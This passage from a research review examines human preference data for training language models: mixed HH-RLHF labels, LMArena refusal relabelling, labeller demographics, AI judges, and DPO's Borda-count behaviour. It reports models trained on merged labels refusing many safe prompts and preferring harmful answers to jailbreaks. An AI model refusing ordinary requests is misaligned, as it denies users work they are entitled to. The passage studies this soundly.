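*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) explains that HH-RLHF merges two collections whose labellers followed different instructions. In the helpful part, which makes up about 73% of the data, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful answer, taking accuracy and comprehensiveness into account. In the harmless part, they tried to provoke the model into harmful replies and then identified the more harmful of two answers, ignoring everything else. The other answer was labelled "chosen", so in this part the label means only that the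 answer was judged less harmful.

Chehbouni and colleagues read 4,200 of the chosen conversations from the harmless part. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained why the request was harmful. In 44.5%, the answer was harmless because the model had failed, such as by producing nonsense or misunderstanding the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and labellers had chosen them only because the alternative was worse. One researcher read each conversation, so another reader might get somewhat different percentages. Still, many of these answers are bad by any reasonable standard, and the labellers may have followed their instructions perfectly in choosing them.

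Merging the two parts can hide opposite preferences. Movva and colleagues found that deflecting a question or expressing uncertainty lowers the win rate in HH-RLHF by 14 points. Suppose that deflecting lowers it by 30 points in the helpful part and raises it by 30 in the harmless part, where a confused answer often beats a toxic one. If the feature is equally common in both, the average is

0.73 × (−30) + 0.27 × 30 = −13.8.

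The 30-point effects are invented, but they show that a moderate average could result from strong preferences in opposite directions. Such opposing preferences might also explain why the features predict HH-RLHF's labels so badly, since the method uses the answers without the prompt. When Movva and colleagues let the effect of an answer's embedding depend on the prompt, the AUC for HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, compared with an average gain of less than 0.01 across datasets.

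To see what models would learn from the labels, Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three small, older models that had not had extensive safety training. After training on the helpful part alone, GPT-2 Large refused 0.1% of safe prompts and 0.08% of unsafe ones. After training on both parts, it refused 34% of safe prompts and 61% of unsafe ones. Some of its non-answers were apologies for not understanding the question, much like the failed answers that labellers had chosen.

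Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers and found that half mention a trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, usually saying that making models safer makes them less helpful. They argue that this trade-off comes partly from simplistic objectives and low-quality data. Their results support this for refusals of safe prompts, because no plausible weighting of values favours misunderstanding a harmless question. But their argument doesn't account for the conflict over requests that are actually dangerous.

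### Reversing LMArena's votes on refusals

Movva and colleagues regard LMArena's preference against refusals as a safety problem. To correct it, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in up to 1,000 of the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, then trained a 3-billion-parameter reward model on the result. Its accuracy on the safety section of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Its scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error.

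An accuracy of 8.9% means that the original model had learned to prefer unsafe answers, rather than failing to learn about safety. Relabelling a fairly small set of votes, drawn from two LMArena releases of 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons, was enough to change this. The same relabelling also changed LMArena's public ranking. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 16 of the 30 models moved by at least 50 points.

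The stable scores elsewhere are weaker evidence that safety is separate from general quality, because Wu's experiment with reversed labels showed that reward models can still work well when many of their training labels are wrong.

Whether the new labels are better depends partly on values. The strongest examples that Movva and colleagues print for this feature are requests for fiction with disturbing or sexual content. In one, the user wants an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers, and many adults would see no harm in a model writing it. In another, the model objects to a script that dwells on the body of a character who is a minor, and few people would defend that request. Swapping the labels on both examples treats the disputed request the same way as the one few people would defend.

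The feature described as "refuses user's request" also covers more than explicit refusals. It is active in 16% of LMArena's pairs, but a language model checking for explicit refusals found them in only 8.8%. At least 45% of the pairs behind the −31 figure therefore contain no explicit refusal. Some probably contain hedged or partial answers, which people can dislike without objecting to safety rules.

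### Do opposite effects mean opposite values?

Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming problems, because correctness might largely determine those labels and text embeddings probably don't capture it. Their finding that most preferences are specific to one dataset therefore applies only to open-ended conversations. It doesn't affect the earlier evidence about correctness, and it can't show how much of a typical training set depends on values.

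The effects are also correlations, so they don't establish why labellers rejected a response. For example, the 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment is probably due to labellers rejecting irrelevant advice, not to hostility to environmentalism. One user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that use renewable energy. An environmentalist could also judge these answers to be poor, and 75% of the labellers described themselves as politically centre or left.

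A model may still learn a feature that the chosen answers share, whatever the labellers' reasons for choosing them. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, rewrote example answers for 5% of prompts to show a trait such as cheerfulness or overconfidence. They also added, for 5% of prompts, preference pairs in which only the chosen answer had the trait. Models trained on this data acquired the trait, even though no labeller had preferred it.

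The prompts also differ between datasets. LMArena's visitors write their own requests, and someone who asks for a story usually wants the story. The crowdworkers who wrote prompts for the harmless part of HH-RLHF were instead asked to provoke harmful answers and then identify them. The same person could therefore vote against a refusal on LMArena and for one in HH-RLHF without changing their values.

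Comparing judges on the same pairs removes this difficulty. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) applied a similar method to 27,734 pairs from LMArena, PRISM and Community Alignment, using both the human labels and new verdicts from three AI judges. The AI judges agreed with the human labels about 70% of the time. The effect on win rate of fulfilling a harmful request instead of refusing was about six points lower with GPT-5.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with the human labels.

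Six points is much less than the difference of about 45 points between LMArena and HH-RLHF, if we treat complying as the opposite of refusing. This suggests prompts and answers account for much of the conflict between datasets. The comparison is indirect, though, because Wedgwood and colleagues compared people with AI models, and nobody in their study followed HH-RLHF's instructions.

In one analysis, GPT-5.1 agreed with users' votes on Reddit questions about law and academia only about 30% of the time. Two judges with unrelated standards would agree on half of the pairs, so this result would mean that GPT-5.1 and Reddit users have nearly opposite standards. The result is hard to reconcile with Cui and colleagues' reward model, which learned from GPT-4's scores and usually matched Reddit votes. If the vote labels were accidentally reversed, 70% agreement would appear as 30%. A reversal would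 also explain why Reddit users in this analysis seem to favour automated replies that point to external resources. Until someone rules out this error, the 30% figure is poor evidence that GPT-5.1 and Reddit users have different values.

Values are also hard to infer from features of the text. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) compares what PRISM's participants said they cared about with what they rewarded. Their stated priorities matched the qualities they perceived in answers but, on average, hardly matched text measurements meant to capture those qualities. People may therefore reward what they value even when the measurements suggest otherwise.

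Differences between labellers within one dataset are better evidence, because everyone followed the same instructions and judged answers from the same source. Movva and colleagues estimated how much each feature's effect varies between individuals in Community Alignment. Labellers disagreed by far the most about paragraphs versus lists. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Adjusting this preference for each person, using up to 16 of their conversations, raised the AUC on their other conversations by up to 1.1%. The gain is small but statistically significant, and supports the earlier finding that many stable disagreements concern taste.

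Sustainability was also among the five most divisive features. Its average coefficient was −0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.22 between labellers. If the individual coefficients follow a normal distribution, about one labeller in ten would prefer the answer that emphasises sustainability. The effect also varied with political leaning, so irrelevance can't fully explain the penalty.

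## Does it matter who the labellers are?

In Community Alignment, labellers' reactions to answers that emphasised sustainability varied with their political leaning. This is a labeller-identity effect, a difference in labels, or in the model trained on them, that results from who did the labelling. If such effects are large, a chosen label may reflect what one group values and be a poor measure of general quality. To measure these effects, researchers have to show different groups the same kind of answers, train a model on each group's labels and compare the results. Ali, Zhao and colleagues did this with 1,095 people in the United States and Germany (*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, 2025).

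### How the groups rated the answers

Ali and colleagues took their prompts, all about gender, from BeaverTails and from collections of prompts meant to provoke harmful or biased answers. A 7-billion-parameter model without safety filters generated the answers, and was sometimes instructed to respond as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Each participant rated five random answers from a pool of 1,761 on five criteria, which produced 27,375 ratings. The criteria were toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness (whether the answer recognises the user's emotions) and sensitivity (whether it is thoughtful, encouraging and open). Participants judged one answer at a time on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". About three people rated each answer, and their ratings differed in 85.3% of cases. This figure includes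 cases where they differed only between "agree" and "strongly agree".

Ali and colleagues then estimated how each group's ratings differed, holding participants' other characteristics constant. They report, for example, that men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. These percentages are changes in odds. If 40% of women agree that an answer is toxic, 18% lower odds mean that about 35% of men do. The last column below applies each difference to the same 40% starting point.

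| Group | Compared with | Criterion | Change in odds | If 40% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | −18% | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | −21% | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | +27% | 46% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | +28% | 46% |
| Black participants | White participants | Emotional awareness | +44% | 49% |
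| Black participants | White participants | Sensitivity | +58% | 51% |
| Aged 51–60 | Aged 18–30 | Helpfulness | −41% | 28% |

The paper's abstract gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness, but the detailed results give that figure for sensitivity. Participants in Germany and the United States did not differ significantly on any criterion.

The researchers estimated 70 differences, of which these seven were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce three or four. Only three would clearly remain significant under the strictest correction for running so many tests: the older participants' ratings of helpfulness, the Black participants' ratings of sensitivity and the men's ratings of stereotypical bias. The researchers trained models on other comparisons, where the evidence of a difference in ratings is somewhat weaker.

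### From ratings to trained models

DPO learns from pairs, but the participants had rated single answers. Ali and colleagues therefore built pairs by labelling the answer with the better rating on one criterion "chosen" and the one with the worse rating "rejected". They say little about how they matched the answers. DPO normally compares two answers to the same prompt, and the pool probably held at most five answers to any prompt, one for each way of instructing the model. With five randomly drawn answers each, only about 2% of participants would have seen two answers to the same prompt. Most pairs therefore probably compare ratings from two different people, so an answer could be "rejected" just because its rater was stricter.

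The resulting labels record which answer members of a group found less toxic or more emotionally aware, not which one they preferred overall. The labels could therefore show that two groups perceive toxicity differently, but not that they weigh it differently against helpfulness, which is what the value-resolution reading is about.

The researchers trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's pairs. GPT-4o-mini then rated each output's toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and its emotional awareness as either 0 or 1.

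| Labels from | Compared with labels from | Criterion | Average difference across the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | Conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants | Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women | Men | Toxicity | −0.035 |

A difference of 0.049 means about five more outputs in every hundred counted as emotionally aware. All three differences were statistically significant, but none carried over significantly to the other criterion. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings did not differ significantly in emotional awareness from models trained on men's.

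Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242 compared with the untrained models. That is about seven times the gap between models trained on women's ratings and those trained on men's, so men and women seem to have taught the models largely the same thing about toxicity. Identity mattered more for emotional awareness. Training on everyone's ratings raised that score by only 0.083, and the gap between models trained on liberals' ratings and those trained on conservatives' was more than half that amount.

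The two criteria also overlap a good deal. Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on the emotional-awareness ratings. We would expect this if both sets of labels mostly separated good answers from bad ones, so it somewhat supports the shared-quality reading.

### How secure are the differences?

All seven models learned from the same ratings, so their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the choice of model, but not that another sample of women and men would produce the same gap.

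The groups also rated partly different answers. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings on each criterion, enough to cover no more than 39% of the pool. The researchers used the same number of ratings from White participants. If the researchers picked those at random, only about a third of the answers in one training set would also appear in the other. Some of the gap between the two models may come from which answers each group saw. Training two models on random halves of one group's ratings would show how large a gap arises without any difference in identity.

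People within each group disagreed a lot too. Agreement on toxicity, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. It was 0.38 among both women and men. A model trained on women's labels has learned from many different standards, so "the female view" of toxicity is a poor description of what it learned.

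The subject matter probably enlarges the differences. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) notes, from a review of earlier research, that labellers' characteristics seem to matter most when the text is about those characteristics, as when gay people judge homophobic comments. How much men and women disagree on questions about gender is therefore a poor basis for estimating how much they would disagree about recipes or tax advice.

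Conservatives and Black participants rated the answers as more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their labels scored lower on emotional awareness. Generous rating alone can't explain this gap, because adding one point to every answer doesn't change which answers win, so the labels used for DPO stay the same. The groups may have ranked the answers differently, or the more generous raters may have given so many high marks that their ratings distinguished less well between good and bad answers.

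GPT-4o-mini's scoring standard may be a third cause. If it is closer to White liberals' standard of emotional awareness, models trained on White liberals' labels will score higher. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two human experts on 50 outputs and found 85% agreement. This is good enough to detect large changes, but the groups differ by only 3.5 to 5 points, so a slight bias in GPT-4o-mini could account for the differences. Asking members of each group to judge the outputs would test this. Black readers might find the model trained on Black participants' labels more emotionally aware, and Ali and colleagues' description of the White-trained models as an improvement would then depend on who was judging.

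### Does keeping disagreement make models safer?

Ali and colleagues also compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters. In the table, more negative numbers mean larger falls in toxicity. The numbers of ratings follow from the study design, and the full-consensus figure is estimated from the rate of disagreement.

| Method | Ratings available for making pairs | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
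| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings for each answer | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Take the most common rating | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one person's rating | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | About 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement among raters is meaningful information and that including more perspectives makes models safer.

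However, keeping every rating also gives three times as much data as majority voting and about 20 times as much as requiring consensus. The poor result for consensus may be due to its very small training set. Data volume can't explain all the differences, because averaging starts from the same number of ratings as majority voting and did much better.

But averaging removes disagreement. Ratings of 1, 3 and 5 have the same average as three ratings of 3. If the disagreement had produced the benefit, averaging should have lost most of it, but it lost almost none. A simpler explanation is that an average of three ratings is more accurate than one rating. With about three raters and five possible ratings, majority voting often ends in a tie. The researchers broke ties at random, which would explain why majority voting did hardly better than keeping one person's rating. The comparison therefore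 fits the view that labellers' ratings are noisy measurements at least as well as the view that the differences between labellers need protecting.

The same caution applies to a related test of rating scales, in which models trained on five-point ratings became less toxic than models trained on a yes-or-no version of the same ratings (−0.242 compared with −0.198). The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it again contained less data. It also discarded the difference between mild and strong toxicity, information that would be useful whether the labels measure general quality or one particular value judgement.

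### Groups or individuals?

If demographic groups had distinct standards, knowing a labeller's group should help predict their labels. Orlikowski and colleagues tested this on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States. The people rated how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was, and the safety ratings were of conversations with chatbots. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating a particular person would give a particular text. Some versions of the model received only the text, while others also received the person's age, gender, race and education, or an identification number, or both.

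When the model predicted how raters it had already encountered would rate new texts, demographic details improved its predictions a little, and the rater's identification number improved them much more. Using both was not substantially better than using the number alone. For raters the model had never encountered, the demographic details hardly helped.

The small improvement for familiar raters came mostly from people with a combination of characteristics that nobody else shared, such as the only Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree. The details identified these people individually, so the model could learn their personal habits. There was no consistent improvement for people with common combinations.

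The results also bear on the measurement-failure reading, because a model can't learn how a person rates and apply that to new texts if the person is guessing. The identification numbers helped most on texts where raters disagreed, so much of that disagreement must come from stable differences between people. Some of these differences may only be habits of using a scale, such as avoiding its extremes, which would matter less if the same people chose between two answers.

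The conflict with Ali and colleagues' findings is smaller than it seems. Suppose again that 40% of women and 35% of men would call an answer toxic. The best prediction for any individual is "not toxic", so knowing their gender doesn't improve accuracy. But across thousands of labels, the share of toxic verdicts would be five percentage points lower if only men labelled the dataset than if only women did, and that difference could affect a model trained on it.

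Majority voting can magnify a small difference between groups of labellers. Suppose 55% of one group and 45% of another prefer answer A in a contested pair. A single labeller from each group would choose A at those rates, but a majority vote among 101 labellers would choose A about 84% of the time in the first group and 16% in the second. Large panels reduce random error, but on close questions they also turn a group's slight preference into a fairly predictable label.

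*Beyond Demographics* leaves out political orientation, which was one of the three characteristics in Ali and colleagues' training experiment. Its results also conflict with a 2023 study by Fleisig and colleagues, which it cites. In that study, demographic details improved predictions, while identification numbers made them worse than predictions from the text alone. Which of the two helps more may depend on the dataset and on how the model takes in the information.

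### The 8% figure

*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) analyses 6,920 English and Spanish tweets, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. Its abstract attributes 8% of the variance in the labels to demographic factors, but the main text more carefully attributes that 8% to demographic factors and residual error together.

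The number probably doesn't measure demographics at all. The researchers estimated how much the labels varied between tweets (33.72), between individual labellers (5.54) and between the two languages (0.30). A model of this type also assumes a fixed amount of random variation, π²/3 or about 3.29. These figures reproduce the 92.3% that the researchers report for everything except the last 8%:

(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) / (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 0.923.

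In these figures, the tweets account for about 79% of the variation and individual labellers for 13%, after allowing for demographics. The remaining 7.7% is the fixed random variation. Gender, age, ethnicity, education and region entered the model separately and aren't part of this calculation, so their share could be smaller or larger than 8%.

The general conclusion that the text matters most still holds. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar result from Hu and Collier (2024), who found that personal characteristics accounted for less than 10% of the variance in several sets of labels.

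Even if labellers' identity explains only a small share of the total variance, it can still affect contested cases, so a low overall percentage doesn't settle whether it affects conflict pairs. Most tweets are clearly sexist or clearly not, and almost everyone labels them the same way. But if a White labeller in Europe would call a tweet sexist half of the time, Mohammadi and colleagues' estimates imply that an otherwise similar Black labeller in Africa would do so only about 24% of the time. This figure combines two uncertain estimates that point in opposite directions, since Black labellers were more likely to see sexism and labellers in Africa much less likely. Gender had no significant effect in this study, even though the task was to recognise sexism.

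### Do labellers in different countries want different answers?

Ali and colleagues found no country effect, but their data came from Germany and the United States, both rich Western countries, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the world. PRISM covers people from more varied backgrounds. According to Mohammadi and colleagues' summary of its results, culture, age, gender and personal values led to substantial variation in how people rated answers for helpfulness, creativity and fit with their own beliefs. But PRISM's participants started their own conversations, so a group that gave lower ratings may have had different standards or may have asked questions that chatbots handle badly.

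Community Alignment grew out of a study of 15,000 people, with representative samples from five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that these people's preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 leading language models did. Labels can't reveal a difference in values if the answers don't differ in values, so the usual ways of collecting preference data can't capture people's diversity, the paper reports, even on two of the most prominent dimensions along which values vary around the world. If groups of labellers differ only slightly in an ordinary dataset, this may be partly because the answers they compared were too similar.

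PLURAL, a dataset from 2026, builds value differences into its preference pairs. It contains about 500,000 pairs, derived from an existing survey of values, that represent people in 20 countries. Training on a country's pairs brought models closer to that country's survey profile, reducing the error by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives. In a blind test, 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting answers more representative of their national values.

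These results show that models can learn national values from preference pairs, but not that ordinary preference labels reflect such values. PLURAL's labels are based on what people told a survey about their values, whereas a labeller in Brazil who compares two explanations of a tax form may apply no distinctively Brazilian value. PLURAL also preserves differences within each country, which matters because an answer that represents India on average will still misrepresent many Indians.

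### AI judges as labellers

When an AI model labels the pairs, its labels may also match some people's judgements better than others'. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four sets of texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, using three prompts for each set. They compared about 75,000 AI labels with those of human labellers whose gender, race or education was known.

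The estimated chance that a model agreed with a member of a given group was always between 46% and 55%. The group that the models agreed with more also changed between datasets. They agreed more with White labellers on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White labellers on one of the two toxicity sets. They agreed more with men on the toxicity set of Wikipedia comments and less on the other. The amount of disagreement among labellers about a text predicted the models' agreement with them far better than any demographic characteristic did. Brown and colleagues conclude that AI labelling doesn't substantially under-represent particular groups.

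That conclusion holds for broad categories such as "White" and "non-White", which can hide opposite differences within them. The study also left out politics and nationality. A gap of a few points could still matter for Ali and colleagues' results, because they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and the group differences they measured with it were the same size.

*The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on texts that people had rated for hate speech, offensiveness, violence or acceptability. It looked for "ghost predictions", which are labels that a model gave but none of the human labellers did. The larger models were more confident in these predictions than the smaller ones. All four models' labels consistently differed from those of certain groups, including labellers from sub-Saharan Africa. Lai and colleagues suspect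 that the cause is the text the models were first trained on, though they did not test this directly.

Their method is indirect. They reduce each labeller to three numbers that summarise how far the model's predictions were from that person's labels, and they describe the model using only its ghost predictions, so the result concerns cases where the model agrees with nobody. Developers also rarely make such small models their first choice as judges. The result doesn't contradict Brown and colleagues' findings, since a model can treat men and women in one country almost alike and still be far from the typical view in another region.

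The individual differences that Orlikowski and colleagues found may be a bigger problem for AI labelling than group differences. In Mohammadi and colleagues' data, a typical labeller's personal leaning can turn an even chance of calling a tweet sexist into about 91% or 9%. Among a hundred labellers, such leanings mostly cancel out. But GPT-4 scored every answer in UltraFeedback, so any leaning it has affects every label in the same direction. Adding other AI judges may not help much. The three models in Brown and colleagues' study came from different companies but mostly favoured the same groups within each dataset.

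Developers might try to vary an AI judge's identity by describing a person for it to imitate. Mohammadi and colleagues told models to answer as someone of a given gender, age, ethnicity, education and region. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 76% to 75% on English tweets and from 75% to 77% on Spanish tweets. Llama 3.3 70B did worse in both languages. The researchers appear to have measured accuracy against the majority label for each tweet, so a model might have scored lower for correctly imitating someone with a minority view. But Orlikowski and colleagues compared predictions with the ratings of the people described, and an untrained Llama model also did poorly.

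### Who labels for the laboratories?

AI companies have published little about the people who label their data, and the available figures are old. According to *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025), half of OpenAI's labellers were Filipino or Bangladeshi and the largest age group was 25 to 34, while Anthropic's were mostly White. The paper gives agreement rates between labellers of 76% for OpenAI, which had selected people partly for agreement, and 63% for Anthropic, which had selected them for good writing. These rates date from the time of GPT-3 and Anthropic's first assistants. Both companies may have hired very different people since then, and AI judges now do part of the labelling.

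Weak evidence suggests that a labeller's nationality is a poor guide to the values a model learns from their labels. Lodoen and Orchard cite research by Anthropic which found that language models' views tend to match those of Western audiences. If labellers' national values passed straight into a model, OpenAI's early models should have shown signs of Filipino and Bangladeshi values. The evidence is weak because the research was not designed to trace the effect of labellers, and the text used in pre-training also shapes a model's views. OpenAI's labellers worked to the researchers' instructions, and a Bangladeshi labeller who follows them carefully may reproduce the judgement of researchers in California about what a chatbot should say. Anthropic's looser instructions gave its labellers' own backgrounds more room to affect the result.

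## What does DPO learn from labels on which people disagree?

The choice of labellers affects how many labels each answer gets, but DPO doesn't use information about who gave them. It fits a single set of scores to everyone's labels, so when labellers disagree, the scores combine their preferences. The combined scores can favour an answer that most labellers would vote against, or one that benefits people less on average.

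### From the Bradley–Terry model to the DPO loss

DPO comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that every answer y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and that the chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ is chosen over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

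Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of five points gives over 99%.

In RLHF, the developer fits r to the labels and then trains the language model to maximise

average r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the starting model. KL measures how far the first set of probabilities has moved from the second, and β sets the penalty for moving. DPO pursues the same goal without a separate reward model, in four steps:

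1. The best possible π has a known form, π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1.
2. Solving this for the score gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
3. Z(x) is the same for both answers in a pair, so it cancels when we subtract one score from the other. If y_w is the chosen answer and y_l the rejected one, the difference is h = β log(π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)).
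4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the observed label is σ(h). DPO makes the observed labels as probable as it can by minimising the loss −log σ(h), averaged over all pairs.

The language model thus acts as its own reward model, and an answer's score reflects how much more likely training has made it.

DPO can turn a narrow majority among labellers into a much larger majority in the model's answers. Suppose 55 out of 100 labels on a pair favour A and 45 favour B, and let h be A's lead. Each label for A pushes h up with a force of 1 − σ(h), and each label for B pushes it down with a force of σ(h). The forces balance when σ(h) = 0.55, which means a lead of 0.2 points. If these are the only two answers and the starting model gives them equally often, the trained model's odds of giving A are (55/45)^(1/β). It therefore gives A 55% of the time with β = 1 and 88% of the time with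 β = 0.1, a common setting.

Most datasets have only one label per pair, so the model has to estimate the 45% from labels on similar pairs. The theorems below instead assume plenty of labels for every pair.

### Where the single score enters

The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer but not on the labeller. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input, including the labeller's identity, the criterion they were told to apply, and their mistakes.

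In HH-RLHF, the hidden context is whether the labeller was told to judge helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness labels, one on the harm labels and one on both. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Agrees with labellers about helpfulness |
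|---|---|---|
| Helpful part | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmless part | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both parts | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Merging two sets of labels with different aims produced a reward model that preferred the harmful answer a quarter of the time, which nobody had intended. A distributional reward model trained on the same labels preferred it 13.4% of the time when the researchers used its most pessimistic scores. The context was only partly hidden here, because a provocative prompt is a good clue to which instructions the labeller had. There is no such clue when labellers who follow the same instructions differ.

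Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, repeat the derivation of DPO with a separate score r(x, y; u) for each type of labeller u. The share of labels for y₁ is then

average over u of σ(r(x, y₁; u) − r(x, y₂; u)).

If we want the model to maximise the average score, step 3 gives the average of the labellers' score differences. DPO then treats σ of that average as the share of labels that favour an answer. The real share is the average of the labellers' individual σ values, which usually differs from σ of the average when labellers disagree. This is because σ flattens out, so a labeller who prefers an answer by ten points chooses it hardly more often than one who prefers it by five.

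One anonymous label per pair isn't enough to detect this disagreement. Suppose everyone in one population prefers A by one point, so that each labeller picks A 73% of the time. In another population, 73% of people always pick A and 27% always pick B. In both populations, 73% of labels favour A, so DPO would train the same model on either dataset, even though the first population shares a preference but labels noisily and the second is divided. Asking the same people to label the pair again would help to distinguish the two populations.

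### A third answer can change the winner

Suppose that 55% of labellers rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, while 45% rank them B, C, A. All of them choose according to their ranking. A beats each of the other answers with 55% of the votes, so it wins every head-to-head comparison. But B beats C with 100%, which gives B the best average win rate:

- A: (55 + 55) / 2 = 55%
- B: (45 + 100) / 2 = 72.5%
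- C: (45 + 0) / 2 = 22.5%

If labellers compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 0.53 for B, 0 for A and −0.99 for C. These scores only approximate the three results, because no set of scores can reproduce them all.

| Comparison | Actual votes | What the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 55% for A | 37% for A |
| A against C | 55% for A | 73% for A |
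| B against C | 100% for B | 82% for B |

The fitted scores predict that most people prefer B to A, but most people prefer A. If we remove C and refit the scores, A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, with hidden context, the fitted scores rank answers by their average win rate against the alternatives. This is the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below them. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. Shirali and colleagues show that DPO's learned scores also rank answers by Borda count, and they allow some answers to appear more often than others.

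How often each answer appears then affects which one comes first. If a developer draws both answers in a pair independently from a pool in which A and B are equally common, B comes first only when C makes up more than 10% of the pool. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third answer's share from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. More data doesn't help, because the effect isn't a sampling error.

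B could be a reasonable compromise, since nearly half of the labellers rank A last and nobody ranks B last. It is harder to defend letting the choice between A and B depend on how often the dataset happens to include C, which nobody ranks first.

To see how common such reversals might be, Shirali and colleagues took 1,519 questions from Pew opinion surveys and treated the options for each question as competing answers. They estimated how much different groups valued each option, then varied how often the options appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136 (9%). In half of those 306 cases, moving less than a quarter of the sampling probability from one set of options to another was enough to change the ranking. The ranking was stable for the other 80% of questions, so disagreement doesn't always make the result depend on sampling.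 However, survey options aren't chatbot answers, and the researchers had to assume a model of how people choose.

The Borda count can also reward dishonest voting. In the example above, if the 55% who prefer A claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would drop to 45% and A would come first. A paid labeller who sees random pairs has little reason to do this, but visitors to a public voting site might do it to promote a particular style of answer.

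### A mild majority and a strong minority

Now suppose there are only two answers. 60% of labellers prefer A by 2 points and 40% prefer B by 10, and each labeller chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. The share of labels for A is

0.6 × σ(2) + 0.4 × σ(−10) = 0.6 × 0.8808 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 52.8%.

DPO therefore learns a lead of 0.11 points for A, but B is better by 2.8 points on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.8). With β = 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, DPO produces a model that gives A about 76% of the time. A model trained on the true average would almost always give B.

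No other method could do better with these labels alone. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.11 points would also choose A in 52.8% of labels, but in that population A, not B, is better on average. A method that uses only the labels can't distinguish the two populations, so whichever response it picks will be wrong for one of them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a version of this impossibility for labellers who always choose the answer they prefer. Shirali and colleagues extend it to any model in which small changes in people's scores cause small changes in how they choose. In one proof, they multiply everyone's scores by a large number and add enough indifferent people to keep the average the same. For example, 1% of people might prefer B by 100 points while the other 99% don't care. B is still one point better on average, but only 50.5% of the labels favour it. As the indifferent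 share grows, the share of labels favouring B approaches 50%, and no fixed amount of data is enough to reliably recover which answer is better on average.

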